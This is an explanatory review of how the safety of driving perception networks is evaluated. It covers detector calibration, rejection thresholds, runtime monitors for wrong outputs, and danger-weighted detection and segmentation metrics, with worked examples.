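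The example depends on counting all 8 boxes around a real person as correct, as Schwaiger and colleagues did. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) counts only the highest-scoring match as correct and duplicates as errors, which would make the raw boxes look much worse. The result also depends on the required overlap. When Schwaiger and colleagues lowered it to 0.5, the error of Faster R-CNN rose only from 6.9% to 7.8% after the strictest suppression.

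RetinaNet was underconfident before suppression. Its training uses focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already handles well and so discourages high scores. Suppression at 0.75 nearly removed its calibration error, but at 0.5 its low scores were too high and its high scores too low. Whether suppression harms calibration therefore depends on the detector and the settings. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) also reports overconfident object scores after post-processing.

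Schwaiger and colleagues then tried to correct the scores with histogram binning, which replaces each score with the precision of similarly scored boxes in a separate part of the data. This reduced Faster R-CNN's calibration error to 1.1% on the raw boxes. Binning fitted separately to the boxes left by suppression at 0.5 reduced the error on those boxes to 1.6%. But when they corrected the raw scores first and applied suppression afterwards, both detectors became overconfident. A calibration figure measured on the network's raw boxes may therefore not hold for the boxes that remain after suppression, which are the only ones the planner receives. The safety argument needs a figure measured on those remaining boxes, with the suppression settings that the car will use.

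### Image position and box size

An average over the whole image can hide local errors, so Schwaiger and colleagues also sorted boxes by centre position and by height and width. They used the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) from *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), which applies the same formula to bins defined by several features at once. Both detectors tended to be worse calibrated near the image border, perhaps because the frame cuts off part of the object. Histogram binning removed most of this difference.

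Finer bins need more data. Suppression at 0.5 cut the Faster R-CNN boxes from 37,355 to 4,496, and the researchers ignored bins with fewer than eight boxes. When they sorted boxes by score, position and size together, they ignored 414 bins before suppression and 528 after. The error measured this way appeared to fall with suppression, from 9.5% to 7.8%, but the ignored bins make that improvement hard to interpret.

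### Zero error with useless scores

A detector can have zero calibration error even if its scores do not separate correct boxes from wrong ones. Suppose it gives every box a score of 0.8, and 80 of its 100 boxes are correct. All the boxes fall into one bin, where the average score equals the precision, so the calibration error is zero. But any score threshold either keeps all 100 boxes or discards them all. Rejecting uncertain outputs, which Henne and colleagues studied in 2020, would be impossible with this detector. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) makes the same criticism of binned calibration metrics in general.

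The scores lack refinement, the ability to separate cases with different chances of being right. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) illustrates this with two weather forecasters. One always gives a 50% chance of rain, and the other gives either 0% or 100% and is always correct. Both can be perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella.

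The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), depends on both properties. For the constant detector it is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. A second detector might score 50 boxes at 1.0, all of them correct, and 50 at 0.6, 30 of them correct. It also has 80 correct boxes and no calibration error, but its Brier score is 0.12. Lower is better, so the Brier score correctly ranks the second detector higher, since only that detector's scores help distinguish correct boxes from incorrect ones.

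Errors of opposite sign can also cancel. Suppose the constant detector reports 50 nearby and 50 distant pedestrians, and 48 of the nearby boxes but only 32 of the distant ones are right. Precision is 0.96 nearby and 0.64 far away, so the score of 0.8 is 0.16 too low for nearby boxes and 0.16 too high for distant ones. Precision over all 100 boxes is 0.80, so the calibration error is zero. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) uses the term grouping loss for the loss that comes from giving one score to cases with different true probabilities. Sorting the boxes by distance would expose the problem here, but as with scenario coverage, someone has to think of checking distance first.

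### Missed objects

A pedestrian the detector misses has no box and no score, so the miss does not count towards the calibration error. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) shows a consequence of this for detection transformers, a newer type of detector that outputs a fixed set of several hundred boxes per image. Training encourages these detectors to give one box per object a calibrated score and the other boxes scores close to zero, even when those boxes are well placed. A low-scoring box may therefore mark a doubtful object, such as a person on a billboard, or be a spare box around a real pedestrian.

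The system usually uses a score threshold to choose which boxes to keep. Park and colleagues varied this threshold from 0 to 1 and found that D-ECE was lowest near 1, where the system discards almost everything. The few remaining boxes are nearly all correct, and D-ECE doesn't penalise missed objects. A developer who tuned the threshold to minimise D-ECE would get a well-calibrated detector that misses most pedestrians.

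They propose averaging over real objects instead of boxes. Their object-level calibration error computes a Brier score for each object and assigns a penalty of 1 if no remaining box overlaps the object sufficiently. This error was lowest at a threshold of about 0.3 for one of their detectors and about 0.5 for another. Averaging over objects seems a better basis for a safety argument, although it still gives a distant parked car the same weight as a child directly in front of the vehicle.

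A planner also needs the probability that a given area of road is empty, which box scores don't provide. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tried to derive it from the scores of two ordinary detectors. Recalibration reduced the error from 0.99 to 0.002 for test regions of one fixed size, but for regions of other sizes the error was about as high as without recalibration.

### Whether calibration metrics agree

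Calibration error has many definitions, and the same change can lower it under one and raise it under another. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) adjusted the scores of a detection transformer with Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve. D-ECE compares scores only with whether boxes overlap an object enough to count as correct, while LaECE, a localisation-aware version, also accounts for how closely the boxes fit. Fitting the curve for D-ECE lowered D-ECE from 12.8% to 0.9% but raised LaECE from 13.2% to 16.3%. Fitting it for LaECE instead lowered LaECE to 11.5%.

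Which method performs best can also depend on the score threshold. A training method called Cal-DETR had a lower D-ECE than its rivals at the customary threshold of 0.3, but rescaling the ordinary detector's scores worked better at every other threshold that Kuzucu and colleagues tested.

However, Park and colleagues compared D-ECE with a close relative of LaECE across six detectors and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.98. They used only the boxes that best matched real objects, and had not tuned the detectors to either metric. The two results are compatible, because metrics may agree fairly well on detectors tuned to neither but diverge once a developer optimises for one metric, which is when the developer is most likely to report it.

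Testers who use the same definition of calibration error can still disagree, because they have to estimate the error from a finite sample. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that guaranteeing an accurate estimate of ECE requires assumptions about the data. In a comparison of estimators for classifiers with several classes, *V-ECE* (2026) reports that its own estimator's ordering of eight models had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the true ordering. The other estimators reached at most 0.73.

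*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) covers regression models that output a number, such as a distance, and an estimate of its uncertainty. The researchers compared 13 metrics for the quality of these estimates on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets. On the real data, the metrics fell into two main groups, with a few outliers, and the two groups' rankings were partly reversed. The researchers then applied four recalibration methods. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one metric improved while another got worse, so a developer could claim success by reporting only a metric that improved.

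Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because most of the metrics measure both the size of the errors and the calibration of the uncertainty estimates. In a more informative test, Wibbeke and colleagues generated perfectly calibrated predictions and then damaged them, for example by shrinking every stated uncertainty by 10%. Metrics based on how often the true value falls within stated limits almost always detected the damage. Scores that evaluate the whole predicted distribution, including the regression version of the Brier score, generally did not.

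Two metrics did best overall. One, the coverage width-based criterion, combines the width of the predicted intervals with a penalty if too few of them contain the true value. The other, the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), sorts predictions into B bins by their stated uncertainty and compares it with the actual error:

ENCE = (1 ÷ B) · Σ |stated uncertainty − actual error| ÷ stated uncertainty

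The stated uncertainty and the actual error are both root-mean-square values within a bin. If a model states an uncertainty of 2 metres and its errors are typically 3 metres, that bin contributes 0.5. ENCE succeeded with planted faults, but it also ranked the synthetic datasets in roughly the opposite order to most other metrics, so that success does not show which metric to trust.

### Changes of weather and data

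A detector's calibration may get worse when conditions change. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Calibration error rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night for a detection transformer, and from 0.20 to 0.26 for Faster R-CNN.

The small detector YOLOv8n did much better on calibration, with an error of 0.016 in clear weather and 0.014 at night, but it missed many more people at night. Its recall for people dropped from 45% to 25%, and its mean average precision fell by 57.5%. Its reports of people remained about as precise as before. The additional people it missed did not affect the calibration error, so someone who monitored only calibration would have concluded that the detector was slightly more trustworthy at night.

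The very low values may also be due to boxes with scores near zero. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that detectors produce many of these. Nearly all of them are wrong, as their scores imply, so they lower the average error. If 90 of 100 boxes have scores near zero and no gap between score and precision, while the other 10 have a score of 0.9 and a precision of 0.5, the average error is only 0.04.

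Recalibration can also fail when the data changes. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted a correction on images from COCO and reduced D-ECE on other COCO images from 12.8% to 1.3%. When they fitted the same kind of correction on a different image collection, D-ECE on COCO was 14.2%, worse than with no correction. However, a correction fitted on ordinary street scenes still reduced a localisation-aware error from 18.5% to 10.0% on the same kind of scenes with added fog.

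*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer image-classification networks were underconfident on familiar images, whereas older networks tend to be overconfident. On a newly collected set of similar images, the newer networks made more mistakes, but their calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 because their confidence rose relative to their accuracy, offsetting the original underconfidence. Correcting the scores beforehand removes the underconfidence that would offset such a shift. Under the most severe image corruptions, one network's calibration error was 0.034 higher with a standard correction than without it.

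## Remaining error: wrong outputs that pass as certain

A planner can ignore a detection with a low confidence score or treat the low score as a warning. The car can then slow down, pull over or hand control to a simpler function that engineers have verified. In *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, Weiss and Tonella (2021) call the component that triggers this fallback a supervisor. A supervisor makes the system safer only if it rejects wrong outputs.

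*Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) proposed two metrics that measure remaining error directly, which calibration does not. Its starting example is a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a harmless static object. The mistake may kill someone if the network's confidence is high, but low confidence can trigger the fallback so that the car avoids the collision.

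### Remaining error and remaining accuracy

An output counts as certain if its confidence score is above a threshold, and as uncertain otherwise. The system acts on certain outputs and falls back on uncertain ones, which gives four cases:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Normal operation | Needless fallback |
| Incorrect | Undetected error | Error caught |

The two metrics come from the left-hand column:

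Remaining error rate = certain but incorrect outputs ÷ all outputs

Remaining accuracy rate = certain and correct outputs ÷ all outputs

A developer needs both, because a system that rejects every output has a remaining error rate of zero but is useless. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 900 of 1,000 images. The cautious one rejects 80 of its 100 wrong outputs and 100 of its right ones. The permissive one rejects 20 wrong outputs and 20 right ones.

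| | Cautious | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Remaining error rate | 2% | 8% |
| Remaining accuracy rate | 80% | 88% |
| Share of images in fallback | 18% | 4% |

Whether the cautious classifier is the better choice depends on how disruptive the fallback is. A clinic could perhaps send 18% of its scans to a doctor, but a car that takes ten images per second and brakes at every uncertain one would brake almost twice a second.

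### Five ways to estimate uncertainty

Henne and colleagues compared five sources of confidence scores:

- Softmax: the last layer of an ordinary classifier turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest serves as the confidence score. This costs nothing extra, but the scores of deep networks are often too high.
- Monte Carlo dropout: many networks randomly switch off some of their neurons during training. This method keeps doing so in use, runs each image through the network many times (here 100) and averages the results.
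- Deep ensembles: developers train several networks (here seven) from different starting weights and average their outputs.
- Learned confidence: the network has an extra output c between 0 and 1. During training, the prediction p becomes c·p + (1 − c)·y, where y is the right answer, and the network incurs a penalty of −λ log c, with λ setting its size. A low c therefore pays off only on images that the network would probably get wrong.
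- Evidential deep learning: the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and little evidence in total means high uncertainty.

The test images came from three public collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, such as trucks and dogs) and a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. For each method, the researchers moved the threshold from 0 to 1 in small steps and plotted remaining accuracy against remaining error.

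Deep ensembles did best on all three collections, with learned confidence a strong second. On CIFAR-10, deep ensembles could cut the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2% if the developer accepted a remaining accuracy rate of 75%. About 88% of the outputs were right to begin with, so the developer would reject roughly 13 right outputs for every 10 wrong ones and send nearly a quarter of all images to the fallback.

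On the digits, error fell from 0.3% to less than 0.1% with little loss of accuracy, although Henne and colleagues warn that such differences often depend on a handful of images. On the traffic signs, learned confidence, dropout and softmax gave similar results, but the softmax curve ended early, so no threshold could bring its remaining error as low as the other methods'.

Deep ensembles were also the best calibrated. Learned confidence and evidential deep learning were less well calibrated because they often gave low scores to correct outputs, but they still rejected most of the errors. They could do so because rejection depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer halves every score and the threshold, calibration gets worse but the rejected outputs stay the same. Good calibration also does not guarantee useful rejection, as the detector that gave every box a score of 0.8 shows.

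### Limits of the comparison

Henne and colleagues tested learned confidence on VGG16, a deeper network than the six-layer one they used for the other methods, because it worked considerably better there. The choice of network matters, since softmax scores from VGG16 were much less useful for reducing error than those from the small network, and dropout barely varied VGG16's outputs. The results therefore compare combinations of method and network. This may be what a developer needs, but it does not show how much of learned confidence's second place is due to the method.

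The traffic-sign results exclude evidential deep learning because it did not perform reasonably on either network. Traffic signs were the dataset closest to driving, so this poor performance is a reason for caution about the method.

The remaining error rate also counts all errors alike, so misreading a stop sign as a speed limit adds as much to it as misreading a limit of 50 as 60. All the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the study did not test the methods in fog, in darkness or on objects that the network had not been trained on. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) nevertheless included the trade-off between the two rates in an appendix to their templates for assurance arguments, which suggests that engineers found it useful.

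Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested rejection under changed conditions. They used six image collections and added corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and new classes. Their metric was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, a tester sorts the outputs by confidence, calculates the error rate when only the top one is accepted, then the top two and so on, and averages these rates.

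For softmax scores on CIFAR-10, this average was 0.56% on ordinary images and 9.3% on corrupted ones, so a remaining error rate measured on ordinary images could be far lower than the rate in bad weather.

Jaeger and colleagues also tested learned confidence. It slightly outperformed softmax on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, as it had in the earlier study, but did worse on ordinary images from the other five collections and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. None of the published methods they tested beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of conditions. They did not test deep ensembles, so their study does not contradict the strongest result of Henne and colleagues.

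Rounding had even put softmax at a disadvantage in earlier comparisons. A very confident network gives many scores so close to 1 that standard 32-bit arithmetic stores them as exactly 1, so a supervisor can no longer rank them. This happened to about 82% of one newer network's CIFAR-10 scores. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic cut the AURC from 0.35% to 0.10% on the same network and images.

### Averages over all thresholds

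Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main metric for rejection. Two years later, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which Jaeger co-wrote, found serious flaws in AURC. The criticism concerns what the errors are divided by. The cautious classifier above gets 20 of its 820 accepted outputs wrong, or 2.4%. This share, the selective risk, is what a patient wants to know after the system has accepted a diagnosis. The 20 errors are also 2% of all 1,000 outputs. Traub and colleagues call this share the generalized risk, and it is the same as the remaining error rate.

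AURC averages the selective risk over all thresholds, which gives enormous weight to errors near the top of the list. For example, suppose three methods each rank ten outputs by confidence:

| Positions of the wrong outputs | Average selective risk | Average remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The methods in the top two rows make the same number of errors and rank them equally well, with a right output scoring higher than a wrong one in half of all pairs. Yet the average selective risk is twice as high in the top row as in the second. It is even higher in the top row than in the bottom row, although the method in the bottom row makes more errors and ranks them worse.

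Traub and colleagues propose averaging the remaining error rate instead. They call the result AUGRC. With a for accuracy and R for the probability that a right output has a higher score than a wrong one:

AUGRC = (1 − R) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

At 90% accuracy, AUGRC is 0.05 if the confidence scores are random and 0.005 if they order the outputs perfectly. It always improves when either accuracy or ranking improves. In a comparison of 13 kinds of confidence score, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

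AURC penalizes very confident errors heavily, which may appeal to a safety engineer because such errors get past any practical threshold. But in one comparison of two methods on CIFAR-10, AURC favored the one with lower accuracy and worse ranking because of a few very confident errors. The images behind these errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so some of the extra penalty came from mistakes in the ground truth. A deployed system also usually has one threshold, and a safety argument needs the two rates at that threshold. An average over thresholds nobody will use is mainly helpful to researchers comparing methods. Traub and colleagues also distinguish choosing a system for a particular use from benchmarking methods in general.

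### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A confidence threshold is the simplest form of runtime monitor, a component that checks a function while it is in use and rejects outputs it classifies as unsafe. Many monitors look for unfamiliar inputs instead, an approach called out-of-distribution detection. The idea is that networks do well on inputs like their training data and badly on others. To test such a monitor, researchers usually mix ordinary test images with altered images or images of new classes, and measure how well it tells the two groups apart.

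Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) object in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this test measures the wrong thing. A network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. Suppose a network gets 50 of 500 ordinary images wrong and 200 of 500 darkened images wrong. One monitor rejects all the darkened images and no others. Another ignores brightness and rejects 45 of the errors on ordinary images, 180 of the errors on darkened images, and 25 correct outputs from each group.

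| | Darkness monitor | Error monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Darkened images rejected | 100% | 41% |
| Ordinary images rejected | 0% | 14% |
| Remaining error rate | 5% | 2.5% |
| Remaining accuracy rate | 45% | 70% |

The darkness monitor scores perfectly on a benchmark for unfamiliar inputs, while the error monitor scores poorly. But in use, the error monitor lets through half as many errors as the darkness monitor and keeps the function available much more of the time.

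It is also unclear where unfamiliarity begins. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55% and 38%. A tester could call the images at the 80% step familiar or unfamiliar, and the choice would change every monitor's score. It is usually much easier to tell whether an output is wrong, because the test images have labels.

To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers built 54 test scenarios by pairing 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two types of network. The sets contained new classes, altered images and adversarial examples. The researchers first simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is easy when the tester knows which images are unfamiliar. With new classes, every output on an unfamiliar image is wrong, but the median share of errors the detector caught was below 93% because it missed the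 errors on familiar images. With altered and adversarial images, it missed more errors and rejected many correct outputs.

They then compared six existing monitors, and the results depended on the test. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, records the range of neuron values that each class produces in training and rejects anything outside it. It was clearly the best at catching errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar inputs. For the monitors that needed a threshold, they used the threshold that worked best on the test data, so the results are probably better than a developer could expect in use.

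Judging monitors by errors also suggests a way to improve them. Developers normally fit a monitor to all the training images, including those the network gets wrong, which teaches it to accept some errors. When Guérin and colleagues left out the images the network got wrong, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision.

Unfamiliar inputs remain dangerous, and monitors that use a classifier's outputs or internal states may be poor at detecting even those. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. A monitor based on distances between the network's internal features scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from familiar images, where guessing scores 0.5. The training had not required the network to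 learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

Confidence scores can also fail to show that an input is unfamiliar. A classifier may be unsure about a familiar input, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 4, yet confidently label a dog as a cat when it has never seen a dog. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) gives a theoretical explanation for such failures in a common type of classifier. *Is Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 2020) compared uncertainty methods on novel inputs, which the study by Henne and colleagues had not done. The methods could detect some of these inputs with a reasonable loss of accuracy, but were not reliable enough on their own.

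The practical answer is to include unfamiliar inputs in the test set but score the monitor on how well it detects incorrect predictions, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of threshold choice, also defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

### What happens after a rejection

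The remaining error rate stops at the supervisor's decision. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, extend the evaluation to the system around it. They give every situation a score for safety and another for progress with the mission, and define three metrics as averages over all inputs:

- Safety gain: safety with the monitor minus safety without it.
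- Residual hazard: safety with a perfect function minus safety with the actual function and its monitor.
- Availability cost: mission progress without the monitor minus progress with it.

In the simplest version, an accepted error scores 0 for safety and every other outcome scores 1. A rejected correct output scores 0 for the mission. Residual hazard then equals the remaining error rate. The cautious classifier above would have a safety gain of 8%, a residual hazard of 2% and an availability cost of 10%. A developer can instead base the scores on crashes, and Guerin and colleagues show that this can change how a monitor is judged.

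They tested an emergency braking system in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if a detection appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun glare, and scored the monitor in two ways:

| | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
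|---|---|---|---|
| Scored on detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Scored on collisions | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good when scored on detection errors. It caught about three quarters of the frames with an error and wrongly rejected only 6.5% of all frames. However, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the time the car spent moving by 80%.

The loss of availability is so much higher because each simulation ended when the car braked, so one early false alarm removed all the driving that would have followed. A real car could set off again, so the 80% figure is probably too pessimistic. The safety result is based on only about eight cases, since roughly 15% of the simulations led to an accident without the monitor. Its direction is still plausible, because a monitor may catch many harmless errors while missing the few that lead to a crash.

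Rejecting an output can also be dangerous. In another test, a drone that had lost its position looked for a safe place to land, and the monitor checked each candidate area for roads and buildings. If the monitor rejected all of them, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on individual areas, but only about a third when scored on where the drone finally landed, because it sometimes rejected a good area when no other was available. The remaining error rate does not include this kind of harm, since it counts every rejection as safe.

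Later papers that adopt the three metrics include *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026). The second paper applies three monitors in sequence to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the operating domain, the second checks image properties such as brightness, and the third looks for unusual values inside the network. The monitors cover different dangers. For example, simulated fog changes the image but not the recorded position, so the position monitor cannot detect it.

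Dario and colleagues count an image as wrong if it contains any missed or false runway, and score each image separately. This makes the metrics easy to compute, but it relies on the assumption that failed in the braking test. A false alarm counts as only one wrong image in this evaluation, but it can make a pilot abandon the whole landing.

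## Perception metrics that weight errors by danger

Most benchmarks rank object detectors by average precision (AP). Like a count of wrong images, it gives every error the same weight. To compute it, a tester sorts the detector's boxes by confidence score and lowers the threshold step by step, so that more and more boxes count as detections. With Pₙ and Rₙ for precision and recall at step n:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

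Suppose a street contains four cars and the detector reports five boxes, which from most to least confident are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Recall rises by 0.25 at each right box, where precision is 1, 1 and 0.75, so average precision (AP) is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.69. AP is the same whether the car the detector missed is 5 metres ahead in the same lane or parked 60 metres away, because the formula contains only counts of right and wrong boxes. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over several classes of object, such as cars and pedestrians.

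nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, ignores cars more than 50 metres away. Its own detection score combines mAP with a term for errors in properties such as position, size and heading. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, deleted five vehicles per scene from otherwise perfect detections. The nuScenes score stayed roughly the same whether the missing vehicles were near or far, fast or slow.

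A simple correction is to weight each type of mistake by its severity, as in the table of confusions that Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2018. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of objects of class i that the network reports as class j, and wᵢⱼ the weight of that confusion:

Weighted error = Σ wᵢⱼ · nᵢⱼ ÷ Σ nᵢⱼ

Suppose two classifiers each get 10 of 1,000 objects wrong. One mistakes 10 buses for lorries, an error with a weight of 1, and the other mistakes 10 pedestrians for background, an error with a weight of 100. Their weighted errors are 0.01 and 1. The order seems right, but the factor of 100 comes entirely from the weights somebody chose. The weights in the table also don't depend on position, so overlooking a pedestrian on a distant pavement counts as much as overlooking one in front of the bumper.

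### Scattered and clustered pixels

Networks for semantic segmentation, which label every pixel of an image, have a similar problem. Their usual metric is pixel accuracy:

Accuracy = correctly labelled pixels ÷ all pixels

Suppose two images each have 400 misclassified pixels. In one, the errors are scattered over the sky and the outlines of buildings. In the other, they form a 20-by-20 block on a pedestrian. Pixel accuracy is the same for both, but only the block could hide part of a person from the planner.

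Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, propose a test that tells such images apart. They first work out how much of the world one pixel covers. If 1,080 rows of pixels span a height of 10 metres at a distance of 50 metres, each pixel covers about 0.93 cm there, so a single wrong pixel is harmless. The test then has three steps:

- Region: ignore errors outside the part of the image that matters most for driving.
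- Edges: ignore errors on the border between two objects if the network chose the class on the other side of the border. The correct label is often doubtful there, and the planner should keep a safety margin anyway.
- Density: slide a square window of k × k pixels over the image, and declare the image unsafe if the remaining errors fill too much of any window:

wrong pixels in the window ÷ k² ≥ α

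The tester chooses the density threshold α and the smallest window size that could matter for safety. The tester must also check larger windows. If the four corners of a 3 × 3 block are wrong, every 2 × 2 window inside it has a density of 1/4, but the whole block has a density of 4/9. With α at 0.4, only the 3 × 3 window exceeds the threshold.

To save time, the algorithm skips window sizes that cannot fail. With 10,000 wrong pixels and α at 0.5, no window of 142 × 142 or more can have half its pixels wrong, so the search starts at 141. If the worst window of that size contains 1,000 wrong pixels, the next size worth trying is 44.

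The researchers trained a network on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and set the smallest window to 20 pixels and α to 0.5. Of the two images they show results for, the one with 86% accuracy failed the test and the one with 84% passed. The two criteria can therefore disagree, but we cannot tell from two selected images how often they do, and no vehicle acted on either of them.

The settings also need a justification that the paper does not give. The region that counts has 70% of the image's height and 60% of its width, so the test ignores 58% of the image, which may include a child about to run into the road from the side. All confusions have equal weight, so mistaking a pedestrian for road is no worse than mistaking road for a pedestrian. Cheng, Knoll and Liao invite readers to add severity weights. (They also write that a pedestrian labelled as background should count for less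 than the reverse. This is probably a slip, but it shows how easily a wrong weight could get into such a table.)

### The object criticality model

For object detectors, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, replace the count of objects with a sum of weights. Their object criticality model assumes that the car and the object both keep their present speed and direction. It uses the distance d between them now, the distance r at which they will pass each other, and the time t until they do. Each quantity gives a score between 0 and 1. For distance, it is:

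κ_d = max(0, 1 − (d ÷ D_max)²)

The scores κ_r and κ_t have the same form, with limits R_max and T_max. The object's weight combines all three:

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d) · (1 − κ_r) · (1 − κ_t)

One of the paper's settings has limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds. Suppose a parked vehicle is 24 metres away, and the car will pass it at a distance of 12 metres in 4 seconds. The scores are 0.36, 0.64 and 0.75, and the weight is 0.94. (*Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), which uses the model, calls this a linear combination, but the scores are multiplied together.)

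Two metrics use the weights. Safety-weighted recall is the share of existing criticality that the detector found, and reliability-weighted precision is lower when phantom objects appear in places where they could make the car brake. With κ for weights from the ground truth and κ′ for weights from the detector's own estimates of position and speed:

Safety-weighted recall = Σ κ′(detected) ÷ (Σ κ(detected) + Σ κ(missed))

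Reliability-weighted precision = Σ κ(detected) ÷ (Σ κ′(detected) + Σ κ′(phantom))

Both have a maximum of 1. Errors can cancel in the recall because its numerator and denominator use different weights. Suppose a detector misses a car with a true weight of 0.4 and finds another with a true weight of 0.5, but misjudges the second car's speed and gives it a weight of 0.9. Safety-weighted recall is then 0.9 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4) = 1, the maximum, despite the missed car.

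The model can also give equal weight to objects that are not equally dangerous, which it was meant to prevent. If any of an object's three scores is 1, its weight is 1, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi intended. But an object exactly on a collision course has r = 0 and therefore κ_r = 1, however far away it is. A stationary car 5 metres ahead in the same lane and one 50 metres ahead both get the full weight, even if the approaching car is so slow that it needs almost a minute to reach the distant one.

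Ceccarelli and Montecchi computed a weighted version of average precision for nine detectors on nuScenes, with 1,500 combinations of the three limits. How often the ranking changed depended on how close a reported car had to be to the real one to count as a match:

| Maximum distance for a match | Settings in which the ranking differed from the AP ranking |
|---|---|
| 0.5 metres | 567 of 1,500 |
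| 4 metres | 1,425 of 1,500 |

Many of these changes were between detectors with nearly equal scores. With the 4-metre limit, for example, one detector scored 0.889 in ordinary AP and another scored 0.886, but in a weighted version the first scored 0.9264 and the second 0.9293. The paper gives no margins of error, so some of the swaps may be noise. In the settings with the 0.5-metre limit, the two camera-only detectors still ranked last, far below the seven that used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

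Weighted scores were also generally higher than ordinary ones, because distant cars are hard to detect and count for less in the weighted scores. The highest values came from limits of 25 metres, 5 metres and 2 seconds, which exclude most traffic from the two collision scores. Ceccarelli and Montecchi warn that these limits may be impractical and recommend deriving them from the requirements of the application. They do not say how, and the choice strongly affects the weights. Limits of 5 metres on passing distance and 2 seconds on time would reduce the weight of the parked vehicle in the example above from 0.94 to 0.36.

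### Planning KL divergence

Philion and colleagues avoid choosing weights by hand. They give a planner the true objects in a scene and then the detected ones, and measure how much its plan changes. The planner is a neural network that outputs a probability for each position the car might occupy over about the next four seconds. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities, added up over the future time steps:

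PKL = Σ D( plan with true objects ‖ plan with detected objects )

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) ÷ Q(x) )

Perfect detection gives a PKL of 0, and higher values are worse. Suppose that, given the true objects, the planner assigns a probability of 0.9 to driving on and 0.1 to stopping, and that a falsely detected car in the lane reverses these probabilities. The PKL is then 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76. A falsely detected car in a nearby car park doesn't change the plan, so the PKL stays at 0.

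PKL measures how much the plan changes, so it does not distinguish a needless stop from a crash. A missed car can get exactly the same score as the phantom in the lane. If the planner would stop with a probability of 0.9 given the true objects, but drive on with a probability of 0.9 given the detected ones, the divergence is again 1.76.

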